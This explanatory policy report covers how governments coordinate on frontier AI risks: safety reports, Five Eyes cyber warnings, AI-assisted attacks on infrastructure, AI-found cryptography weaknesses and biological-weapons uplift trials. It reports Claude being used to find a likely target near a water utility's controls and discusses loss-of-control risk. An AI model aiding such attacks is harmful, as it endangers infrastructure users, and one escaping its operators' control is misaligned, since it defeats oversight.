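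Influential figures in AI have warned governments about concentration of power. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that the world faced three major threats: catastrophic misuse, loss of control and concentration of power (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). At the same meeting, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei urged governments not to let AI power gather in a single company or country (The Free Press Journal, *AI Leaders Urge UN For Global Safeguards*, 2026). "Market concentration", the phrase used in Paris in 2025, is much narrower and concerns competition between firms. Bengio also worries about politicians using AI against their opponents (Transformer, *Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). Governments have an obvious reason to leave out that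 risk, because including it would implicate them.

AI summits have deliberately left out military use. The 2025 Paris summit statement opens by noting that it covers only civil uses of AI, in line with the earlier summits. Governments therefore count it as a shared risk if a terrorist uses a model to find a flaw in a power grid, but they have no common wording for an army that does the same. During the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres warned of "killer robots" and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, called for human control over machines on the battlefield. The Elders, a group of former national leaders and other retired public figures, put the premature use of commercial AI in weapons first among three urgent problems, ahead of human rights and the environment. The former leaders among them can make this demand more easily than serving presidents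 because they no longer have armies to equip.

### How governments get common evidence

The *International AI Safety Report* is governments' main joint attempt to agree on the facts about AI risks. The UK government commissioned it, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Staff at the UK AI Security Institute and at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, run its secretariat.

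More than 30 people write the International AI Safety Report, under lead writers, chapter leads and Yoshua Bengio as chair. They send early drafts to specialists in each subject. A consolidated draft then goes to the panel of nominated experts, a group of senior scientific advisers, and reviewers from industry and civil society. The writers consider the comments and incorporate them "where appropriate". They have full discretion over the content, so governments can object to a finding but can't remove it.

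The lack of an American nominee matters more politically than scientifically. The writers include researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton, and reviewers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI commented on the draft. Two of the senior advisers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. But the US government has not formally taken part, so it can distance itself from the findings.

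Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to emerging risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new UN scientific panel. The narrower scope makes the report more useful to security officials, but because the writers set that scope before they began, their list of risks isn't independent evidence of which risks matter most.

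The International AI Safety Report concluded that AI systems can find software flaws and write malicious code, and that criminals and state-associated groups use them. In one competition, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The report did not determine whether attackers or defenders would gain more. This is the central question for policy because the same skill can help a hospital find a hole in its network or a criminal break in through it. Bengio was more pessimistic when the report came out, telling Transformer that AI's usefulness to hackers had grown far faster than the ability to detect and block such use.

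The conclusions on biological misuse are more tentative. General-purpose models can provide details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build weapons. Controlled studies suggest that AI gives substantially more help than the internet alone, but larger studies are needed to confirm this. It is also unclear how much the difficulty of obtaining materials still holds attackers back, and whether AI helps people with no training or mainly speeds up those who already have expertise. Researchers have studied chemical weapons less than biological ones, and some keep sensitive results secret.

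Between the two editions, the team published shorter updates in October and November 2025 because the field was changing too fast for a yearly report. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) covers technical safeguards and risk management. The 2026 edition predates the Mythos model that alarmed the G7 leaders.

Some newer shared evidence comes from the UN. On 21 September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, released its first thematic brief. It covered AI safety and the loss of human control, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). Bengio and colleagues had expected the panel to look at AI's broader effects on society, so this choice suggests that concern about control has spread. But because Bengio leads one body and co-chairs the other, their agreement is weaker evidence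 than agreement between two groups with separate leaders.

### Does anyone dispute the extreme risks?

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a Swiss foundation, argues that policymakers in very different political systems have identified the same four dangers. These are cyber escalation, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and autonomous systems that their operators cannot control. China and the United Arab Emirates have published frameworks for frontier risks, South Korea and Brazil have passed laws, and the EU and India have issued guidance. In May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists.

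Governments are also converging on which models to watch. South Korea and China both use a reference point of roughly 10²⁶ FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, proposes a range of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOPs as an international reference point, combined with evidence of unusual capabilities. A shared threshold helps regulators identify the same models, but they can still look for different things when they examine them.

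The four risks are not equally well established as shared. The commentary groups them as risks that nobody disputes, yet describes the one about control as "the most debated". Bengio and colleagues found that experts disagree widely about it because they expect different things of future systems. Some doubt that AI will ever have the necessary abilities, and others take human extinction seriously. The *International AI Safety Report* uses "loss of control" only for cases where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly, but a "control incident" under the Paris Declaration could be much smaller, so a government can report such incidents without believing in the extreme scenario. Mass manipulation has even less support in the joint texts. Governments mentioned disinformation at Bletchley and information integrity in Paris in 2025, but the signatories of November 2026 named neither.

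The most prominent dissenter is the US president. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for regulation and a slower pace of development, and Trump dismissed fears about AI risks as "a hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*. He rejected new rules and wrote on 14 September that his presidency was the only guardrail AI needed. This seems to contradict the claim that nobody disputes the list. But his government has acted on some AI risks. The day after that post, his commerce secretary and the Pentagon's technology chief met an Anthropic executive to discuss safety risks. The administration had also restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models in June and ordered work on a voluntary testing scheme built around cybersecurity. Washington most likely takes hacking seriously, doubts the predictions of catastrophe and dislikes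 anything that looks like global regulation. At the Security Council, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios opposed a worldwide regulator.

China's position has a similar gap between words and policy. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), President Xi Jinping said in Washington on 24 September that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. The day before, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, had called for stronger regulation and emergency response, but also urged countries to promote open-source models. Anyone who considers the removal of safeguards one of the gravest risks would have reservations about promoting such models.

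Governments can name the same risks without ranking them alike. At the Paris summit in 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD brought together developers, officials and specialists from aviation and nuclear power. Participants noticed that AI companies tend to set capability thresholds for the same dangers: CBRN, cyber and autonomy. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of the meeting, reports that some warned against groupthink and against applying one standard where the evidence differs, since cybercrime is well documented and autonomy risks are new. Governments may have taken part of their list from the companies they want to supervise. The list could still be right, but the agreement would be weaker evidence for it than if each government had reached it alone.

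The participants also stressed that any threshold involves a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. The US aviation regulator accepts no more than a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent a safe landing. Nobody has the accident records to calculate such a figure for AI, so governments would have to argue more openly about values. The Seoul ministers had hoped to develop proposals on thresholds before the Paris summit, but that summit's statement contains none.

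How governments rank these risks matters because the remedies differ. A government that fears hackers most will want early access to new models so it can repair its own networks, while one that fears loss of control may want developers to slow down. Amodei suggested to the Security Council that countries begin with narrow agreements that all of them could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Most states have already renounced those weapons by treaty, so they would give up little by agreeing to the ban. The United States would give up far more by slowing development, and Trump has said that a slowdown would only help adversaries such as China.

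## How do governments coordinate on cyber threats to critical infrastructure?

Governments mostly leave this work to their cyber agencies, which exchange technical information about attacks and publish warnings and advice, separately or jointly. The Five Eyes agencies cooperate most closely. The G7 has a narrower group that covers the financial sector and also runs exercises. None of these bodies can order a foreign hospital or water company to repair its network, so their influence depends on whether operators read the advice and have the staff to follow it.

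### How AI shortens the time to respond

An attacker usually begins with a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets an outsider do something the owner did not intend. Turning the flaw into a working attack, called an exploit, has traditionally taken skilled people days or weeks. Meanwhile, the software's maker writes a correction, called a patch, which every organisation that uses the software has to install. A published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, so they try to attack organisations before they install it. Frontier AI models speed up attackers' work because they can search code for flaws and write exploits.

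In 2026 attackers exploited more than 70% of vulnerabilities on or before the day of public disclosure, compared with about 20% in 2018, according to LB.ua's *Економіки G7 планують моделювати атаки за допомогою ШІ на банки* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times and the International Monetary Fund. These percentages presumably cover only exploited vulnerabilities, since attackers ignore most flaws. The share rose 20 percentage points from 2025 to 2026, so it was already about half in 2025, before Anthropic released Mythos. AI has probably accelerated this trend but can't have started it.

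Defenders can use the same models to look for flaws in their own software before anyone else does. Someone then has to write a patch, check that it doesn't break anything and install it on every affected machine, which may require stopping a production line. If one machine is missed, an attacker can still exploit the flaw there.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) reports in *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* that humans still choose the targets, set the objectives and oversee the operation, while machines do more of the work of carrying it out. It adds that scouting a network and breaking into it can now take minutes.

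Old equipment is the most exposed because its owners are slowest to patch it, and some of it has no patches. A hospital may keep a scanner for many years after the manufacturer stops supporting its software. Water and power companies depend on programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that run pumps and valves, and updating one may mean halting the process it controls. Many of these controllers have outdated software and weak passwords, according to a security executive cited in SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure*.

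On 19 August 2026 five US agencies warned that unidentified attackers were using AI-written scripts against Siemens controllers in sectors including energy, water and food. The attackers searched the internet for exposed controllers and disguised their scripts as legitimate monitoring tools. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reported that the agencies called this an "active threat". The agencies' recommendations were sound but hard for small operators to follow. John Watters, head of the security company iCounter, gave SC Media the example of a Midwestern water utility where one person looks after everything from email to the controllers at the treatment plant. He wanted governments to provide funding and shared detection tools, because another advisory would not solve that problem.

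The security firm Dragos found that in an earlier intrusion in Mexico, an unidentified attacker had used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against several government bodies, including a water utility in the Monterrey area. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* describes a 17,000-line program that the attacker produced with AI to steal passwords and move between machines. Claude also identified a system close to the water controls as a likely critical target and looked for a way in. The attempt failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had reached the controls. The attacker's methods were publicly known, and the models mainly made them faster to use.

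### How good are current models at hacking?

By May 2026, Britain's finance ministry, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority had said that frontier models' cyber capabilities exceeded those of a skilled practitioner, at higher speed and lower cost, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. It planned to release the model widely but limit the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

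These judgements are more useful as warnings than as measurements. AI companies define their own thresholds, so "critical" at one company may not match the top level at another, and a comparison with "a skilled practitioner" depends on the practitioner and the task. Governments may have better figures that they don't publish. The US executive order of June 2026, for instance, directs agencies to test models' cyber capabilities in classified settings. Allies without access to those results have to rely on their own tests or on what developers tell them.

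Industry has been at least as alarmed as the officials. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare. They named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some signatories sell both the models and the defences, which is a reason for caution about their tone, but the record of actual attacks independently supports their main point.

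Much of that record concerns agentic offensive frameworks, programs that connect a language model to hacking tools and let it carry out stages of a break-in. The best known, ARTEX, accounted for about 46% of the infrastructure that Canadian analysts observed running such tools worldwide. Its developer closed the source code on 8 October 2026, but people had already copied the project more than 12,000 times. Canadian officials advised organisations to expect any such tool to stay in circulation, much as an open-weight model does. Microsoft has reported that a Chinese hacking group used ARTEX against hundreds of organisations.

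Attacks rose sharply in autumn 2026, and security professionals called October "Black October". Many of the 16 incident-response, technology and insurance firms surveyed by Reuters reported 30% to 100% more breach activity than a year earlier, according to BOL News' *Canada says hackers using AI tools breached government networks*. One firm recorded three times as many attacks. Some of the increase may reflect more worried customers calling sooner, and investigators can't always tell which tools an intruder used. Still, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has responded to many incidents involving these frameworks at federal agencies, local governments and critical infrastructure operators.

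### The Five Eyes warning of June 2026

The heads of six cyber agencies from the Five Eyes countries issued *The AI shift in cyber risk* on 22 June 2026. They were Stephanie Crowe of Australia, Rajiv Gupta of Canada, Catriona Robinson of New Zealand, Richard Horne of the United Kingdom, and two Americans, Nick Andersen of CISA and David Imbordino of the National Security Agency (NSA). The United States had two signatories because CISA protects civilian networks and the NSA, an intelligence agency, protects those used for national security.

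The Five Eyes agencies expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and to transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, but they were less clear about what would happen in that time. A former intelligence official writing in The Cipher Brief took the sentence to mean that models capable of serious attacks would soon be widely available. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* applied it to the attacks themselves, although the agencies also wrote that adversaries were already using AI. Near the end of their statement, they made the more modest claim that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated in months.

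The forecast was vague, but events have supported it. OpenAI announced its "critical" model ten weeks later, and the October surge came within four months. Officials have differed on timing, however. On 4 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the country faced AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, though the American agencies had said in August that such attacks were under way. The British warning may refer only to attacks that disrupt services.

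The signatories addressed company boards and executives more than technicians. They asked them to give cyber staff authority and money, and recommended five practical steps:

- disconnect systems that do not need to be reachable from outside;
- install patches faster;
- deal with old systems that no longer receive support;
- limit who can log in to critical systems, and check those permissions regularly;
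- rehearse the response to a breach, on the assumption that one will happen.

They also urged organisations to use AI for defence, for example to find flaws earlier and notice unusual behaviour.

Critics observed that most of this was familiar, and the agencies themselves had written that the actions were "not new, but are now urgent". According to The Cipher Brief, outside experts who examined the models argued that the threat was not wholly novel. Homeland Security News Wire's *Spy Agencies Say AI Can Help Combat AI Cyber Risks* warned against "hype and uncertainty" and argued that buying AI tools before fixing the basics would be a mistake. These criticisms don't undermine the warning, because if AI mostly exploits old weaknesses faster, the old remedies are the right ones, and the difficulty is getting operators to apply them in days when they are used to taking weeks.

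A stronger objection to the advice to use AI is that two US agencies were telling allied companies to adopt defensive AI while another part of their government was withholding the strongest kind. The agencies published the advice about ten days after Washington barred foreigners from Anthropic's best models. Canada had just gained access to one of them, Mythos 5, and was using it to test government and other critical systems, according to Global News' *Five Eyes issue ‘call to action’*. iTnews' *"Must act now" to counter AI-borne cyber attacks, 'Five Eyes' says* reported that security experts had protested in an open letter that the ban put defenders at a disadvantage, because adversaries had models nearly as capable.

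### Technical advisories and shared guidance

The Five Eyes agencies have published together for years, mostly longer documents for the people who run networks. The June warning stood out because it was a short text for executives, signed by the six agency heads. Computer Weekly called it unprecedented, and the former official in The Cipher Brief could not recall another joint public warning by the Five Eyes partners, but this overstates how new it was.

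A joint technical advisory typically describes an attacker group or attack method, lists the traces left on a network and recommends countermeasures. One agency usually does most of the drafting, and others add their evidence and names. In July 2026, for example, the NCSC and international partners exposed a phishing campaign by a Russian state-supported group called Laundry Bear. An operator in New Zealand can use the listed traces even if the attack took place in Europe. Advisories work best when many victims face the same attacker, and they may become somewhat less useful if AI lets attackers rewrite their tools for each target.

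Governments share guidance on building and running systems more safely. The NSA and partner agencies issued guidance on securing AI in November 2023, and the NSA followed it in April 2024 with advice for defence companies and the owners of national security systems that use AI developed by someone else. In May 2025 the NSA released joint guidance on protecting the data used to train and operate AI. In December 2025, American, Australian and other agencies published the document most relevant to infrastructure, which sets out principles for adding AI safely to operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes. These documents are mainly about protecting AI systems from attackers, while the June statement dealt mostly with protecting other systems from attackers who have AI.

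None of this guidance is binding on companies. National rules can be, but they mainly cover governments' own networks. Before the June statement, Australia's signals intelligence agency updated a security manual that the country's government agencies must follow, according to iTnews. In the United States, CISA can issue binding directives to federal civilian agencies. Its *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) cites one on patching, but the document is only a recommendation for private organizations such as hospitals.

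The response to ARTEX shows how the agencies coordinate when they don't write a joint text. Microsoft described criminals' growing use of the tool on 6 November, and the FBI issued a notice in the middle of the month. Canada's Cyber Centre published its advisory on 20 November, CISA's alert followed on 30 November, and the British also issued one. The alerts agree on the substance, and CISA's links to the others and credits the Canadians' contribution. National agencies can publish sooner this way. But ARTEX had been in public reports since October, and servers running it had been targeting Canadian organisations for several months, so even the separate alerts reached many operators late.

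Allied governments also issue warnings at different times. The United States published an advisory on industrial controllers in August, and Canada issued its own in September about a campaign using AI against the same six sectors. If it was the same campaign, as seems likely, Canadian water utilities waited at least twelve days for their own government's warning, although they could have read the American one.

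### The G7 and the financial system

In their 17 June statement at Evian, the G7 leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI with supervisors, financial institutions and technology companies. They also asked the G7 cyber expert group to share more information and identify best practices, "as appropriate", and encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk more with existing G7 groups. This was less than press reports of an "assessment" suggested. The request had no deadline and did not mention hospitals, water or power.

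The G7 Cyber Expert Group advises the finance ministers and central bank governors on the security of the financial system. It had already taken up AI in a September 2025 statement, which encouraged governments to follow developments, work with companies and universities, and address new risks early (G7 Cyber Expert Group, 2025). Its most practical work is running exercises. On 18 May 2026, a month before the leaders' request, it completed a simulation of a large cyberattack on all seven countries at once. Finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market authorities took part (Bank of Canada, 2026). The group ran a similar exercise in 2024 and has now adopted a long-term strategy for holding them more often.

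This exercise is more demanding than the comparison of national lessons in Sydney because the participants had to practise contacting one another, agreeing on what had happened in the attack and deciding what to tell the public. Such coordination matters a great deal in finance, because a bank's customers may withdraw money if two regulators give contradictory accounts of the same attack.

The main public result since June is the finance ministers' plan for tabletop exercises, announced in Bangkok. Japan's finance minister said their deputies had already been discussing the idea, according to The Indian Express' *G7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyber attacks*. National financial authorities will develop the scenarios, use the results to revise their emergency manuals and possibly invite private banks. LB.ua gives two possible scenarios, in which attackers either use AI to strengthen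 a cyberattack or attack the infrastructure behind AI itself. In the second scenario, if many banks rely on the same AI provider, an attack on it could disable services at all of them, and bank supervisors may have no authority over the provider.

The leaders appear to have pushed forward work that the financial authorities had begun without them. The Bank of England is working with banks on ways to recover from a severe attack, because its deputy governor no longer thinks banks can assume their defences will hold.

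### The breach of Canada's export permit system

A breach in Canada tested the Five Eyes arrangements in late November. On 25 November, five days after the Cyber Centre's advisory, Canada's foreign ministry discovered a breach of NEXCOL, the online system through which companies apply for permits to export military goods. Staff took it offline and restored it on 28 November, according to BetaKit's *AI-assisted cyberattack breached Canada’s military export system, government says*. On 30 November, the government disclosed the breach and wider unauthorised activity, detected over several weeks, that it linked to attackers using AI tools. Officials didn't initially say whether the intruders had taken anything, but a day later they said that about 125,000 documents and 4,600 people or organisations were affected.

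The defence minister, David McGuinty, said the attack had affected numerous ministries. Cybernews' *Hackers use AI to steal 125K sensitive files from Canadian government* reported that several took public websites offline, including a military recruitment site, while cyber staff installed patches with help from domestic and international partners. Neither McGuinty nor his colleagues named an attacker. An unnamed robotics executive blamed Russia in an interview with CTV News, citing Canada's support for Ukraine as the motive, but he gave no technical evidence.

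Canadian officials attributed the attack largely to known techniques and vulnerabilities that AI had helped the attackers find and use more quickly, which is the kind of attack the agencies had predicted in their June statement. The warnings did not protect the government, even though its own cyber chief had signed one of them. The suspicious activity went back several weeks, so the intruders may have been inside before the November advisory. A government with one of the world's better cyber agencies couldn't fix its known weaknesses in time, so a small water utility following the same advice probably won't manage it without direct help.

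The agencies seem to have kept cooperating during the emergency, since the Canadians contributed to CISA's alert of 30 November while dealing with the breach. Political coordination came later. The foreign minister, Anita Anand, planned to raise collective responses to cyberattacks with her NATO counterparts on 2 December, according to Head Topics' *Global Affairs Canada Cyberattack Compromises Over 125,000 Files, Affects 4,600*. The next day her colleague Evan Solomon announced $2 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research on cyber defence, Global News (2026) reported. That is a small sum next to the problem he described.

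Two other public institutions had reported AI-assisted attacks within weeks of Canada's. One attack had disrupted the British welfare and pensions department the week before, and the European Commission had been dealing with another since 22 October. The Canadian government did not link them to its own case, according to WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026). Governments need to compare evidence quickly to find out whether the same tools or people were behind all three attacks. Britain and Canada have long-established channels for this, but the Commission is outside the Five Eyes intelligence alliance and depends on other arrangements.

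The stolen files may also affect allies directly. The robotics executive said that more than half of Canada's defence exports go to the United States, and he feared that the thieves had obtained information about American and other foreign customers. Head Topics' *Canada contained AI-enabled cyberattack on NEXCOL export portal, 4,600 affected* reports that the ministry notified every affected person and organisation. Such a notice can help a company guard against forged emails, but an allied defence ministry would want more detail, such as which weapons purchases the documents reveal. The ministers did not say publicly whether Ottawa had told its partners.

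### The cryptography disclosures

Shortly after Ottawa disclosed the breach, a much more secret problem emerged. Cryptography uses mathematics to protect information and prove who sent it. Banking, messaging and remote control of infrastructure depend on it, and patching one program does little good if the mathematics behind the whole method is weak. Experts had long expected quantum computers, which can solve some problems far faster than ordinary computers, to break much current cryptography one day. Governments had therefore begun planning a move to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics.

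AI has made the problem more urgent. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published attacks they found with the Mythos Preview model. One weakened HAWK, a post-quantum method for digital signatures, and another improved on earlier attacks against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Neither affected systems in use, so Anthropic could describe them openly.

On 2 December, the US Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed findings affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. After consulting the companies, the agencies judged that there was no immediate and widespread threat, but they urged industry and government to speed up their upgrades. They did not identify the affected systems or set technical requirements, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*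 (2026).

In a separate advisory for national security systems, the NSA called the discoveries, together with progress in quantum computing, a "significant threat". CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported that the NSA told operators to isolate and monitor anything they could not fix immediately. The two judgements are compatible because a weakness that requires enormous computing power to exploit may pose no danger to ordinary customers today but still worry an agency that must protect secrets for decades, because adversaries already store encrypted messages that they hope to read later.

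Anthropic and OpenAI issued their own joint statement on 5 December. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), they had found the cryptographic weaknesses independently, reported them to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The companies restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people attack widely used encryption. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* reported that they also plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned. The New York Times had reported that the NSA asked them to suspend such research. The companies argued that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries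 from making the same discoveries.

Allied governments rely on much of the same cryptography, but only American agencies signed the statement of 2 December. Britain responded a day later. Horne said the NSA's advisory concerned "certain forms of cryptographic systems currently in use", which is no more specific than the American text. He kept the existing British target of 1 January 2031 for the most urgent upgrades and recommended a measured approach for most users. Canada's published plan also sets 2031 for high-priority systems and 2035 for the rest, according to BetaKit's *Need for quantum-safe encryption isn’t new, tech leaders say*.

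The difference between 2027 and 2031 has at least two possible explanations. Washington may have told London enough for British experts to conclude that their timetable is still safe, or London may know little more than the public does and have no basis for changing the date. According to IBTimes UK's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and AI Firms Issue Joint Statement Backing Post-Quantum Encryption* (2026), British officials told reporters that the undisclosed discoveries were separate from Anthropic's published research. The laboratories later confirmed this, but the officials could have learned it from a short phone call without seeing any of the mathematics. A large technology company can also change its own systems much faster than a country can change its power grid.

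There is a good case for telling very few people about a cryptographic weakness, because a precise description might be most of what an attacker needs and each additional recipient increases the chance of theft. But a government that knows only that some cryptography is affected can't decide which systems to replace first, and may waste scarce staff time on a system that was never in danger. As a compromise, a government could tell allies which methods to replace and withhold how to break them, although an attacker who learned even the name of a method would know where to look.

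The NSA both protects American communications and breaks foreign ones, so an ally might reasonably wonder whether the agency would reveal a weakness that it could use. In this case, the US government has publicly urged everyone to move to stronger cryptography, which would make little sense if it mainly wanted to exploit the weakness.

Countries outside the Five Eyes are likely to know less. For banks, the G7 Cyber Expert Group seems a natural place to coordinate, since its members already have a roadmap for the transition to post-quantum cryptography. But the G7 Cyber Expert Group (2026) published the roadmap in January in response to quantum computers, and specified that it sets no guidance or regulatory expectations. The United States also has its own interest in helping other countries move quickly, because allies hold copies of American secrets and an adversary can store their encrypted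 traffic as easily as Washington's.

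## How do governments coordinate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks?

Governments coordinate on CBRN weapons mainly through treaties and export controls that are decades older than frontier models. The bodies that run them have begun to take up AI, but so far this has mostly led to discussions, expert reports and recommendations. Intelligence services, testing institutes and developers work largely in secret on the more sensitive question of how much a particular model could help someone build a weapon.

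### What AI can add in each domain

Building a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon takes knowledge, materials and practical skill. AI models mostly supply knowledge, so the danger they add depends on which of the three a would-be builder lacks.

The main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is obtaining the material. The basic physics has been public for decades, but a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which a chatbot cannot supply and which takes large, conspicuous industrial plants to produce. A state with a weapons programme might use AI to speed up its engineering, but it already employs experts.

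A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Building one takes much less knowledge than building a nuclear weapon, and the difficulty is obtaining the radioactive sources that hospitals and industry use and guard. AI probably adds less risk here than for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, which may explain why the Paris Declaration contains no radiological scenario.

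To make a chemical weapon, an attacker needs ingredients that many governments control, and must know how to make the substance and survive the process. AI tools already help chemists plan how to make a compound and predict its properties, including how toxic it is. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, asked a working group of experts to study the matter. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the group concluded that people could misuse the same tools to design or modify toxic chemicals with less time and expertise. It was also concerned about automated laboratories, which carry out experiments with little human handling and sometimes by remote control. These could reduce the need for practical skill as well as knowledge, though most are still in advanced research centres.

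Officials worry most about biological weapons. Biological risks regularly top Britain's national risk register, according to the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026). Much of the written knowledge needed to make biological weapons is public, and ordinary laboratories have much of the equipment. Newcomers lack tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people usually learn by working beside someone experienced. An AI model that could teach this skill would remove one of the main barriers, and researchers can test whether a model does so.

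### How researchers measure uplift

Researchers often report the result of an uplift study as a risk ratio, which is the success rate of the group with AI divided by that of the group without it. A ratio of 1 means AI made no difference, and a ratio of 2 means it doubled the chance of success.

Most public studies had tested people on paper, for example by asking them to plan a procedure. The few in real laboratories were short or had ten participants or fewer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial of 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. After the participants had four hours of training in using AI, the researchers randomly assigned 77 to a group with AI models and the internet and 76 to a group with the internet alone.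 The AI group could use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous requests switched off.

The participants worked in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring genetic material. Together, these tasks approximated building a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers gave them goals but no instructions, and the list of supplies included items they didn't need. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

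The main measure was whether a participant completed all three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates, called the risk ratio, is about 0.79. This figure is very uncertain because so few people succeeded. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore found no significant difference, but this does not show that AI gives no help.

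Other results point to a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a gap just short of statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the gap was larger and statistically significant. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Using a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the increase was probably no more than 2.6-fold.

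The participants' behaviour helps explain the small effect. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video shows what a healthy cell or a steady hand looks like. The models often gave wrong answers on DNA assembly, and novices could not tell. People who used AI more did no better in the cell-growing task. Experts can spot wrong answers and ask better questions, so they might gain more from AI than these students did.

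The trial was weaker than its size suggests. Novices succeeded much less often than the researchers had planned for (about 19% without AI and 40% with it) or than the specialists and skilled forecasters they surveyed had expected. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing the central tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting that effect. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately instead of as one project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their numbers as a worst case. The AI models they tested date from mid-2025, and newer biology tools make fewer of the errors that held participants back.

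Public evidence since then has mostly concerned what models can do when experts use them. In August 2026 the chair of the biological weapons talks in Geneva pointed to recent reports of AI designing viruses that had never existed in nature. Trained scientists carried out this work, so it provides little evidence of what novices could do, but it shows that AI now supplies knowledge that goes beyond textbooks.

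Developers can't wait for an eight-week trial before each release, so they decide for themselves whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known types of weapon and a higher one for novel weapons. In September 2026 it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, and in November it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in advance. The September decision is compatible with the trial, because a cautious company adds safeguards when it can't rule out serious help, while a trial measures whether the help is large enough to detect.

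### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, already covers weapons developed with AI. It bans everything relevant to biological weapons unless the holder has a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit that purpose. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) calls this the general purpose criterion and explains that it extends to pathogens nobody has discovered yet.

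The convention has no organisation to run it and no formal way of checking that its members comply. Countries negotiated a binding protocol on verification in the 1990s, but the talks stopped in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. In 2022 the members set up a working group to strengthen the convention, and its tenth and last session is due to take place in Geneva from 7 to 11 December 2026. A conference in 2027 will then decide what to adopt.

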